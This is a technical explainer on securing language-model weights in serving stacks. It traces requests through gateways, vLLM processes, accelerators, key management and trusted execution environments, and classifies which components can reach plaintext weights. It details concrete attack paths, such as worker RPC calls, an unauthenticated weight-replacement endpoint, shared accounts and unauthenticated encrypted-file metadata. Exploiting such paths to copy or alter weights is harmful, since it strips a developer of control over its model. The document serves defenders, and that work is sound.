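# Trust Boundaries in Language Model Serving: Which Components Hold the Weights and Which See Only Tokens

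## What a language model serving stack is and what there is to protect

A language model serving stack is the set of programs and machines that receives a user's request, runs a language model on it and returns the answer. The model consists of a very large file of learned numbers, called the weights, and a comparatively small amount of code that combines them with the user's text. The company that hosts the model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents and sends users only the model's answers. Most of the stack handles only text, but some part of it has to handle the weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company. The first step in securing the service is to find out which components handle the weights.

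### One request and its route

When a person types a question into a chat application, the application, or client, sends it over an encrypted connection to a gateway, the service's entry point. The gateway checks the user's credentials, counts the request against the account's limits and commonly ends the encryption so that later components can read the text. A router then picks the machines that will handle the request, since a large service runs several models and many copies of each. A scheduler for the chosen copy queues the request and groups it with other users' requests into a batch, because an accelerator (the GPU, TPU or similar chip that does the model's arithmetic) uses little of its capacity when it processes one request at a time.

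The batch goes to a model server, a long-running program that keeps a model loaded. It runs on an accelerator host, a server computer with several accelerators attached. The accelerators do the arithmetic, the model server gathers the output, and the answer travels back through the same chain, usually a few words at a time. Products divide this work differently. For example, the scheduler is a separate service in some stacks and part of the model server program in others, and a diagram with a box labeled "scheduler" could describe either arrangement.

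User requests do not pass through weight storage. Before the first request arrives, the model server fetches the weights from a storage service and copies them into the accelerators' memory, where they stay until someone stops the process. Only the model server and the accelerators handle both the weights and the user's text.

Designers choose separately which components along the route can read the user's words. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for confidential serving, the gateway forwards requests that it has no key to decrypt, and only the machine that runs the model decrypts them. The more common kind of gateway reads every prompt, but neither kind needs the weights.

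### Tokens, weights and what a thief gets

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that three English words make about four tokens. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases in which a model turns a prompt into an answer. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, typically hundreds or thousands of tokens. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next.

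Decode would be very wasteful without a store of intermediate results, the KV cache. At each layer, the model multiplies its current representation of a token, a row of numbers x, by three weight matrices to get a query q = xW_Q, a key k = xW_K and a value v = xW_V. It then compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

softmax(qKᵀ / √d) · V

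Here K and V stack the keys and values of the whole text so far, d is the length of one key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to one. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The formula contains two kinds of secrets. The W matrices are weights, which are identical for every user, while K and V come from one person's conversation. *OpenPcc* cites earlier work that reconstructed users' prompts from these cached values, so the KV cache needs protecting, more for the user's sake than the developer's.

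The largest models in mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Files holding that many weights run to terabytes. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and compares them with a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run such a model. A thief who has the weights needs computing power at roughly that price and a description of the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer's monitoring, usage limits and account bans do not apply to the stolen copy, and the thief can pass it to any number of other people. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak,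 arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

By contrast, an attacker who steals a user's login or API key can query the model, and perhaps read old conversations, until the operator notices and cancels the credential. Cancelling it doesn't undo the exposure of what the attacker has already read, and for someone whose medical history was in a prompt, that loss is just as final. But the attacker has no copy of the model, so the operator still decides who may use it.

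### Walls between programs

Computers can isolate programs from one another in several ways. The weakest in common use is the process, a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, stops one process from reading another's memory, although an administrator can usually override this. A container is a process or group of processes with a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other programs. It still shares a kernel with programs outside it, so a single kernel bug can let an attacker escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a simulated computer provided by a program called the hypervisor. To escape, an attacker has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which normally exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does. Separate hosts share no memory, so an attacker on one needs network or physical access to reach another.

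The order holds only for sensible configurations, since a container with administrator rights over its host is barely isolated from it. It also describes only protection from neighbouring programs. None of these forms of isolation protects a program from whoever controls the layer beneath it. A kernel can read the memory of its processes, and a hypervisor can read the memory of its virtual machines.

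A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system where one side does not trust the other to behave correctly, and so has to check whatever crosses. For example, if the operators of a model server assume that an attacker may one day control the gateway, they will have the server check the length and format of every request, even though colleagues run the gateway. Isolation mechanisms often coincide with trust boundaries, but not always. Two virtual machines separated by an excellent hypervisor still form one zone of trust if a file on the first holds the administrator's password for the second. For the weights, the useful question at each line is whether an attacker who fully controls one side could get them from the other.

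A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area meant to prevent even the host's kernel and hypervisor from reading its memory. The processor enforces the isolation, typically by encrypting the memory with keys that never leave the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that software could not do this alone, because anyone able to load one kernel module could load another to defeat it. A TEE can enclose a single process, a container or a whole virtual machine, and it disables debugging tools that would let an outsider watch the program run. Some accelerators now have a comparable confidential mode.

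Attestation lets a remote party check what software a machine is running. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the boot software, the operating system and the program, and signs them with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. A key service can require this proof before it releases the key to encrypted weights. The proof only identifies the code, so an approved program with a bug that leaks memory will still produce a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the source code and to have some way of confirming that the finished program was built from it.

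### Who wants what hidden from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference request. The model owner trained the model, or adapted someone else's, and wants the weights and architecture hidden from the other two. The data owner, normally the user, wants the same protection for prompts and answers. The service provider supplies the computers or a finished inference service, and wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot see what they want hidden.

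In practice the roles overlap. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and service provider, so it needs to hide the weights only from intruders and its own staff. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that an owner may want to keep the weights out of even its own direct reach from the beginning of training.

Hiding the data and hiding the model are also independent goals, because data and weights take different paths through the system and need different protections. A service may prevent its own operator from reading prompts but leave the weights unencrypted in a storage bucket. A model owner therefore cannot assume that a vendor advertising "confidential inference" also protects the weights.

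### Why the weights have to be in the clear

Encryption easily protects weights in storage and on the network, but protecting them is harder while the model runs. Inference consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and the circuits that multiply need the unencrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the computation requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights, so in any ordinary stack some component holds plaintext weights for as long as the service is up.

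Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. Most work applying it to language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs a row of numbers into one ciphertext and supports approximate addition, multiplication and rotation of the row. Each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget, which the server has to restore with a computationally heavy operation called bootstrapping. Functions such as softmax are not made of additions and multiplications, so designers replace them with polynomials or repeated approximation steps, which add to the computation.

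The fastest recent figures cover only prefill, in which the model processes the prompt before generating an answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports prefill times for 128 encrypted tokens, about a hundred words, on Llama-3-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights. Prefill took 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, 25.3 seconds on eight H100s and 94.5 seconds on a single H100. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds on one H100 for an input of the same length.

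Generating an answer takes far longer. Yu and colleagues report 5.2 to 6.8 minutes for each token that Llama-3-8B generates on one A100 GPU, depending on how much text precedes it. At the lower figure, a hundred-token answer takes more than eight and a half hours. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reached 33 seconds per token with the slightly smaller Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s. Reported times in this field need some caution, because *Cachemir* (2026) gives less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on an A100, but Yu and colleagues measured 8 to 10 minutes when they rebuilt that system in their own framework.

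For comparison, unencrypted decoding can go about as fast as the chip can read the weights from its memory. Eight billion weights at two bytes each make 16 gigabytes, and an A100 reads about two terabytes a second, so each token takes at least about 8 milliseconds. Encrypted decoding on the same chip is tens of thousands of times slower. The gap is shrinking quickly. On BERT-Base, an older and much smaller model, You et al. used a single A100 to beat the time reported by a 2025 system by a factor of 24.5. The gap would still have to shrink for a good while before anyone could run a chat service with encrypted decoding.

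Even if encrypted computation were free and instant, these systems would not protect the weights from the server, and this objection seems to matter more than the speed. The client encrypts the prompt, and the server computes on it with unencrypted weights. Fan and colleagues state that their server holds the weights in plaintext and that they do not try to protect them. Yu and colleagues treat the weights as confidential, but only from the client, since the server that hosts the model has them. One could encrypt the weights as well, though this would make multiplications slower. But in the usual scheme everything in a calculation must be encrypted under the same key, so a user who could decrypt the answer could also decrypt any weights they obtained.

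Trusted hardware is the more practical approach. A component still holds the weights in plaintext, but the hardware is meant to confine them to a better-protected environment. The *OpenPcc* prototype serves Llama-3-8B on commercially available Intel and NVIDIA chips. OpenPcc itself adds a single-digit percentage to GPU computing time, not counting the overhead of the hardware protection.

### RAND's five security levels

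How well model weights must be protected depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's study, the usual reference on this, draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It lists 38 ways of attacking a system to obtain its weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and the military takeover of a site. Five are specific to AI, including prompts that trigger the execution of code and attempts to imitate a model from its outputs. Attackers have already used most of the 38 against some real system.

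The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the one below it can. They rated eight of the attacks as probably infeasible for the lower three classes and feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. Each class has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, with a benchmark list of measures.

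| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access control and access logs for sensitive assets; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers; all encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
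| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND offers the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that confidential computing, which nearly all the experts wanted, was feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

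The levels describe a whole system, so strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has a second, less well guarded copy of the weights, which a thief will take instead.

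## How to trace a request and classify each component

Drawing the boundary around the weights requires listing what every component in the stack holds and what it can do to the others. The list should reveal any forgotten copies of the weights, which a diagram showing only a request's route would omit, and any components that could make new copies.

### The procedure

1. List the components. Start with the route of a request, then add whatever touches the machines along it: storage, the key management system, monitoring, the service that starts containers, the pipeline that builds the software. List processes separately even if they share a container, and count each administrator account as a component.
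2. Record what each component holds in plaintext, in memory or on disk, including anything it holds only briefly.
3. Record its credentials, such as storage keys and access tokens, and the user account it runs under.
4. Record what it can start, alter or read.
5. Draw an arrow from component A to component B if A can run code in B, read B's memory or storage, or obtain the key to B's encrypted data.
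6. Mark the plaintext weights and follow the arrows backwards from them. Every component along the way lies inside the weight boundary.

Steps 2 to 4 are tedious, and you will get them wrong if you only skim a diagram. For example, a component that holds something only briefly still counts as holding it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how weights pass through the host computer's ordinary memory at startup before they reach the accelerator's memory, so the host's memory belongs in the notes too.

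Credentials can spread unintentionally. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, can run its workers on several machines through Ray, a framework for distributed programs. In that mode, it copies nearly every environment variable from its main process to the workers, and these often include storage keys and access tokens. vLLM's *Security* page describes this behaviour and explains how to exclude variables by name.

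Write access to a file can amount to the ability to run code. vLLM keeps compiled code and other intermediate files in cache directories and loads them without checking their integrity, and some of the formats allow arbitrary code execution. A clean-up job with write access to such a directory can therefore run code in the model server, although most people would classify the job as storage maintenance.

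### Reachability and the four classes

In mathematical terms the drawing is a directed graph, and step 6 is a reachability test. Add one extra point W for the plaintext weights. Draw an arrow from A to W if A holds plaintext weights, or part of them, or can obtain the key that decrypts them. Then A lies inside the weight boundary exactly when the graph contains a path

A → B₁ → B₂ → … → W

of any length, including a single arrow. Each component falls into one of four classes:

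- A weight holder has plaintext weights, or a part of them, in its memory or storage in normal operation.
- A weight-capable component holds no weights, but a path leads from it to W.
- A ciphertext carrier stores or forwards encrypted weights, and no path leads from it to W.
- A token-only component handles requests and responses, carries no weights in any form, and has no path to W.

The test is pessimistic about key management systems. It puts such a system inside the boundary even if the system has never had a copy of the encrypted file. This seems right, because weights are encrypted so that they can be kept in less guarded places, and a defender shouldn't assume that a thief with the key will fail to find the file.

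An arrow in the graph can mean full control or only the ability to read, so a path that combines the two may not be usable. Suppose A can read B's disk, and B can log in to C because of the user account it runs under, with no stored password for A to find. The graph has a path from A to C, but A cannot reach C. It is safer to start with too many paths and let a reviewer remove the false ones later, which is possible if each arrow is labelled "control" or "read".

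The test underestimates the risk from software bugs because its arrows show only the privileges that developers intended. For example, a flaw in image-decoding code can let someone who is only allowed to send a picture run code, and the diagram would have no arrow for that privilege. It helps to draw ordinary data flows into weight-holding components as dotted lines, to show that a single bug could turn any of them into a privilege arrow.

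### The processes of a vLLM server

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes four kinds of process. The API server receives requests over HTTP, turns text into tokens, loads any images or sound, and streams the answer back. The engine core runs the scheduler, keeps track of the KV cache and hands out work. A GPU worker loads the weights and runs the model, and each GPU has its own worker. A coordinator balances the load when the server runs several engine cores.

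Three settings determine how many processes start. Tensor parallelism (TP) is the number of GPUs over which vLLM splits each weight matrix. Pipeline parallelism (PP) is the number of groups into which it divides the model's layers. Data parallelism (DP) is the number of engine cores that serve requests side by side, each with its own group of workers. With A API servers, the count is

processes = A + DP + N, plus 1 if DP > 1, where N = DP × PP × TP

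By default, the number of API servers (A) equals the degree of data parallelism (DP). A deployment that splits one model across four GPUs runs 6 processes, made up of 1 API server, 1 engine core and 4 workers. A deployment with two-way tensor parallelism and four-way data parallelism runs 17, made up of 4 API servers, 4 engine cores, 8 workers and 1 coordinator.

Only the workers need the weights. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how a worker starts up, based on the source code as of August 2025. The worker claims a GPU, builds the model's architecture, loads the weights into it, and runs a trial pass to see how much memory is left for the KV cache. Much less data passes between the other processes. According to *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, another reading of the code, the API server sends the engine core a request containing token IDs, gets token IDs back, and converts them to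 text itself. The engine cores report how many requests are waiting and how many are running to the coordinator, which passes these figures to the API servers about every 100 milliseconds. So 2 of the 6 processes in the first example, and 9 of the 17 in the second, could do their work without access to the weights.

vLLM's developers did not separate these processes for security. In the previous version, V0, the scheduler shared a process with the first worker, which saved some communication. When they announced V1, the developers said they had split the two to get a cleaner architecture in which all workers are alike. A future version could merge the processes again for equally good reasons, so the classification needs repeating after major upgrades.

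Which processes hold the weights also depends on the settings. On a single GPU, vLLM's configuration code selects an executor called "uni", whose source shows that it creates the worker and loads the model inside its own process. The engine core then holds the weights, and there are two processes instead of the three the formula gives. Red Hat documents an option for its version of vLLM, off by default, that also moves the API server into the engine's process. With that option on a one-GPU machine, a single process accepts requests from the network, decodes images and holds the whole model.

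### Why the default deployment is one zone

Operators usually run the whole vLLM server in one container. Cortex, a tool that manages vLLM containers, gives the container all the machine's GPUs, the directory with the model files and an access token for downloading restricted models. NRP's *Managing AI Models*, a guide from a research computing platform, also describes a single-container setup and specifies at least as much RAM as the model's size.

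In such a container, every process, including the API server, normally runs under the same user account and sees the same files. The API server needs to open the model directory because the tokenizer files usually sit next to the weights. An attacker who takes over the API server, the engine core or the coordinator can read the weight files without using the GPUs. All 17 processes in the larger example are therefore inside the weight boundary, although only 8 need to be.

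Hiding the directory from the API server would remove one arrow. A second arrow runs through collective_rpc, a function that runs a method on the workers when another process requests it. The single-GPU executor accepts either a method name or code to run. vLLM can expose this function to the network only in a development mode, and the security page calls it "extremely dangerous" there. An attacker inside the API server does not need development mode, because that process already has a client object that add-ons can use to call the function. Whoever writes the configuration also has an arrow, because one setting adds new methods to every worker.

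A third route may exist between processes that share a user account. On Linux, these processes can often read one another's environment variables and, depending on the kernel's settings, may be able to read one another's memory. vLLM recommends separate user accounts or containers only when operators trust some processes less than others and want credentials to stay with the main process. It treats an entire Ray cluster as one trust domain and does not try to separate anything within it.

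An operator who wants the request-handling code outside the boundary has to remove all these paths, and the most direct way is to run that code on another machine. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* support this. A rendering server without a GPU turns the request into tokens, the engine takes those tokens and returns new ones, and the rendering server turns the new tokens into an answer. The renderer needs the token definitions and the chat template (the pattern that arranges a conversation into a prompt), so the operator can copy those files to it without copying the weights.

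The engine has its own HTTP server, and the renderer's class depends on which calls it can make to that server. vLLM's API key protects only certain groups of paths. An unprotected call replaces the model's weights, so an intruder could use it to change the model's behaviour. This call doesn't expose the existing weights, so it does not by itself put the renderer inside the boundary, but it is still worth blocking. A proxy that admits only the generation call blocks it, along with any similar calls added in later versions.

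### Cutting finer than a process

A designer could also divide the worker itself. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a system that sorts the operations in each layer by whether they multiply by weights. Talaria runs those that do, such as the projections that produce queries, keys and values, on an ordinary cloud GPU. It runs the rest, including attention scores, softmax and sampling, in a confidential virtual machine, which masks the user's data before sending it to the GPU.

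The virtual machine holds no weights, but it shouldn't be classified as token-only because it has enough information to estimate them. It has the input E of a projection and, after removing the mask, the true output O = EW, where E has one row per token and d columns, and W is a d-by-d weight matrix. Once the machine has d linearly independent rows of E, it can solve for W. In a model with d = 4,096, a prompt of about 3,000 words could supply enough rows, although rounding errors would make the solution approximate. Talaria's protection of the weights therefore depends on the virtual machine's code not solving for W and on the hardware keeping others out of the machine. A graph of such a system needs one more kind of arrow, from any component that sees a weight matrix's exact inputs and outputs to the matrix itself.

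### The whole stack

The table below extends the exercise from gateway to storage. The second column lists what each component needs for its job. The third lists what it has in typical deployments, which is usually more, though a careful operator will have removed some of it.

| Component | What it needs | What it usually has | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Account data and limits | Every prompt in readable form; a cloud service account | Token-only, unless the account can read weight storage |
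| Router | Queue lengths; which server has which text cached | Prompts as well; an account in the serving cluster | Token-only, unless the account can start or inspect workers |
| API server | Token definitions, prompts, answers | The model directory; the workers' user account; calls into the workers | Weight-capable |
| Engine core | Token numbers, KV cache bookkeeping | The same access as the API server; on one GPU, the weights | Weight-capable or weight holder |
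| Coordinator | Queue lengths | The same container as the workers | Weight-capable |
| GPU worker | Its share of the weights, tokens, KV cache | Read access to all the weight files | Weight holder |
| Accelerator | The same share of the weights, KV cache | The same, in plaintext | Weight holder |
| Host operating system, hypervisor | Control of memory and devices | The ability to read all memory on the host | Weight-capable; weight holder if it caches the files |
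| Orchestrator (starts containers) | Image names, free capacity | The right to start a container with the model directory attached | Weight-capable |
| Monitoring | Counts, timings, errors | Prompts in logs; an agent with administrator rights on each host | Weight-capable |
| Build pipeline | Source code | The ability to change the code that workers run | Weight-capable |
| Key management system | The decryption key and the rules for its release | The same | Weight-capable |
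| Weight storage | A file that it need not be able to decrypt | Plaintext files, or encrypted files with a key it can use | Weight holder or weight-capable; ciphertext carrier if the key is out of reach |

Only the worker and the accelerator need plaintext weights. The host's software is also inside the trust boundary because it controls the layer beneath them, and only trusted hardware can move it outside.

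A router can choose a server without access to the weights. For example, Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating many model servers, can choose a server based on what it has cached. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM* page, Dynamo does this using vLLM's metrics and the events vLLM reports about its KV cache. If a router is nevertheless inside the trust boundary, the reason is nearly always that its cluster account has more permissions than it needs, and restricting those permissions fixes the problem.

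The orchestrator and the build pipeline never handle weight files or prompts, but either can determine what code runs where the weights are. Whether this matters in practice depends on who can approve a change and who would notice it.

These classes apply only to the weights, and a different asset in the same stack needs its own graph. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) traces a prompt through local programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and marks four boundaries where responsibility for the prompt passes from one component to another. Programs copy prompts while parsing, rewrite them with a template, keep them in memory and write them to conversation histories, so a guarantee at one stage does not necessarily hold at the next. Weights are considerably easier to trace because they sit in a few large files that don't change while the model is in service.

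### Boundaries between owners

Most published threat models begin with the question of who distrusts whom. The most thorough is a systematization from November 2026 by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), *From Models to Services*, which covers the security of models that companies offer as a service. It divides such a service into five layers:

- model supply, with the weights and the training data
- the inference runtime, with the scheduler, the KV cache and the accelerators
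- the interface, with the gateway and billing
- context assembly, where an application builds the prompt
- output and its later uses

The provider operates the first three layers. The five trust boundaries separate principals, which are people or organisations with their own interests. Most of these boundaries do not appear in a graph of the weights.

| Boundary | What it separates | What the weight graph shows there |
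|---|---|---|
| TB1 | Client and interface | No arrow, although answers can reveal facts about the weights |
| TB2 | Customers who share a runtime | Nothing, since one process handles both customers' requests |
| TB3 | Developer's instructions, user's input and outside content in one prompt | Nothing, since all three are tokens in one sequence |
| TB4 | Customer and provider | Nothing, as long as the provider runs the machines |
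| TB5 | Provider and its suppliers | An arrow from each supplier whose code runs in a weight holder |

Zhou and colleagues searched four databases, screened 1,487 records and followed citations, which left 120 studies published between 2020 and 2026: 52 on attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 on defences. They coded each study by layer, adversary and security goal. A second author independently coded a quarter of the studies, and Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 across items.

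The literature concentrates on behavioural integrity, which covers jailbreaks and prompt injection and accounts for 53 studies, or 44.2%. Confidentiality of the model and of application prompts accounts for 25. Three goals that matter to paying customers or regulators (receiving the model one pays for, availability at a bounded cost, and accountability) together account for 16. These proportions are rough because the team took only a representative sample of the very large literature on behavioural integrity, whose true share is probably higher.

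Some other findings matter to anyone who wants to rely on a published defence. Of the attack and measurement studies, 64.3% included a real commercial service, compared with 30% of the defences. Only 5 of the 20 defences of behavioural integrity were fully tested against attackers who adapted to them. All ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect a customer from the provider need the provider's cooperation to work. Only 7 of the 120 studies covered more than one layer. None examined how protections at different layers combine, which matters here because a path in the graph typically runs through several layers.

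Dividing the system by principal exposes problems that reachability does not. Two customers whose requests share a worker occupy the same point in the graph, yet one may be able to guess the other's prompt from response times. A provider can also quietly substitute a cheaper model without changing any arrow in the graph. An audit cited by Zhou and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints had a different distribution of answers from the published weights. The reachability test also misses some leaks of the weights themselves, because it covers only access to the stored numbers, not what answers reveal about them. Attackers have recovered one layer of production models from ordinary API responses.

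Listing the principals can also reveal components that an engineer working from a process list might miss, such as whoever uploaded the model file. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that found 91 models with malicious code that runs on loading. The weight graph shows this risk as an arrow from the uploader to the worker that loads the file, but only if someone listed the uploader as a component.

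For someone guarding weights, the more serious omission is that the scheme draws no boundary between the internet-facing gateway and the worker that holds the model, because the first three layers all belong to the provider. The scheme files the weights under model supply, although in a running service the plaintext copy is in the runtime's memory. Every attack on model confidentiality that Zhou and colleagues tabulate starts from outside, with someone studying answers or timings. None of their six adversary classes covers an intruder who breaks into the gateway and works inwards, or an employee who copies a file. They explicitly exclude general cloud and hardware security, which is reasonable for a survey of research on language models, but most of the 38 attack routes in RAND's study fall in that area.

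Jain and colleagues draw a different trust boundary, based on who controls the hardware. They trust the entire virtual machine that serves the model, including its operating system, drivers and serving software, and distrust the physical machine, its connections and neighbouring tenants. This boundary is useful for a company worried about its cloud provider, but it doesn't protect against a compromised API server, which is on the trusted side with the worker.

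To combine the two kinds of division, the person drawing the graph can write the owner's name next to each component. Arrows between components with different owners then need a contract or a technical check, since one organisation would otherwise be trusting another to behave well. A scheme like that of Zhou and colleagues leaves out arrows between components with the same owner, yet these make up nearly every path to the weights when a developer runs the service on its own machines.

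## Storing, decrypting and loading the weights

When a developer serves its own model, most of the paths to the weights exist before the first user request arrives. A model server has to get a very large encrypted file from storage and the key that decrypts it, and every component that helps with either gives an attacker a possible route to the weights. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lets only a TEE have both the file and the key. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, sells most of the parts for such a design and documents them publicly.

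### From checkpoint to decrypted weights

Training ends with a checkpoint, the set of files that contains the finished weights. The owner encrypts it with a data encryption key (DEK), then encrypts that key with a key encryption key (KEK), which stays inside a key management system (KMS):

C = E(DEK, weights)

K = E(KEK, DEK)

This is called envelope encryption. The KMS only has to process K, which is small enough to fit in the file's header, rather than the terabytes in C. C and K are useless without the KEK, so both can be stored in ordinary cloud storage.

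The steps below combine the reference design with the procedure that AWS describes for its own KMS.

1. The owner's machine asks the KMS for a new DEK, receives it both in plaintext and wrapped as K, and encrypts the weights with the plaintext version.
2. The machine uploads C and K to storage, then deletes the plaintext key and the plaintext weights.
3. The host starts the TEE from a prepared image, and the platform measures (hashes) the code in it.
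4. The program in the TEE generates a fresh key pair, with public key pk and private key sk. It requests a signed attestation document that contains the measurements and pk.
5. The program sends this document and K to the KMS. Other programs on the host forward the encrypted connection.
6. The KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the key's policy.
7. If they match, the KMS decrypts K, encrypts the DEK with pk and returns the result.
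8. The program recovers the DEK with sk, decrypts C inside the TEE and passes the weights to the accelerator.

The deletion in step 2 is easy to forget. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a leftover unencrypted copy may be easier to steal than the protected one.

The public key has to be inside the signed document. If it were sent separately, an attacker who controls the host could forward a genuine document with their own public key, and the KMS would encrypt the DEK for the attacker. Replaying an old document doesn't work, because only the TEE that requested it has the private key needed to decrypt the KMS's response. The document can also carry a nonce, a number used once to prove that the document is fresh, and on AWS the certificate used to verify the document's signature expires after three hours.

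The owner keeps the key out of the image because the image is normally not secret, and anyone who gets it could extract the key. A program without secrets can also load many different models, but the measurements then identify only the program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server that hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to its attestation, so a verifier who trusts the server's code can also check which model it is running.

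AWS can attest either an enclave or a whole virtual machine. An enclave is a small virtual machine that, as Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) explains, receives memory and processor cores from its parent machine. These aren't enough for a large model, which also needs accelerators. In September 2025, AWS (2025) added attestation for whole virtual machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips, and connected it to its KMS. Operators can't copy a key policy from one to the other because the measurement numbers have different meanings. PCR4, for example, identifies the parent machine for an enclave but the boot code for a whole virtual machine.

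### What the encrypted file gives away

AES-GCM, a common cipher, can encrypt only about 64 gigabytes with one key and nonce, so encrypted weight formats split the weights into pieces. tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* describes a library from the cloud company CoreWeave that uses a different cipher on chunks of up to 2 MiB. The library decrypts 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores, so decryption need not slow loading much. vLLM supports these encrypted files, according to its *Loading Models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a format for delivering models to customers, gives every weight matrix its own key and can fetch the keys from a remote service.

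tensorizer encrypts only the numbers. The name, shape and data type of each matrix remain readable, and these reveal much of the architecture. The format doesn't authenticate this metadata either, and it doesn't detect whether someone has reordered or cut off chunks. An attacker with write access to storage could therefore feed altered metadata to the loader inside the TEE. Encrypting the whole file with an authenticated cipher avoids both problems. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) takes roughly this approach by shipping the model as an encrypted container image, though this is exploratory work and not a supported product.

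### Two routes into the accelerator

An accelerator with a confidential mode can receive the weights in two ways. It can prove its identity to the KMS, obtain the key and decrypt the weights itself, so the host only forwards ciphertext. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them with a key it shares with the accelerator.

| Component | Accelerator decrypts by itself | CPU TEE decrypts and re-encrypts |
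|---|---|---|
| Loader and network proxy outside the TEE | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, including the staging buffers |
| Model server process on the CPU | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
| Operating system inside the confidential virtual machine | Not needed | Can read the plaintext |
| Accelerator | Plaintext | Plaintext |

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a TEE on the CPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used driver code, patents and experiments on a single H100 GPU to work out how the mode operates. The driver inside a confidential virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU and derives a set of keys from it. To copy data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer in memory that the host can read. The GPU's copy engine fetches the data, checks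 it and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory.

All the code and data pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, argues for putting the CPU side in a TEE for the same reason, because the process that runs the model server handles plaintext weights. The drivers, the Python libraries and vLLM itself are also inside the TEE.

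Gu and colleagues could not determine how well the system protects transfers by ordinary CUDA programs, because NVIDIA's code for these transfers is closed-source. Model servers normally load their weights using CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, so this is a considerable gap in what outsiders know about the design.

If the accelerator decrypted the weights itself, all of the CPU's software would be outside the weight boundary. But the weight file would already have to be in its final form, because current model servers often use CPU code to split and convert the weights before sending them to the accelerator.

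A makeshift option for accelerators without a confidential mode is to treat the whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. The weights then cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight".

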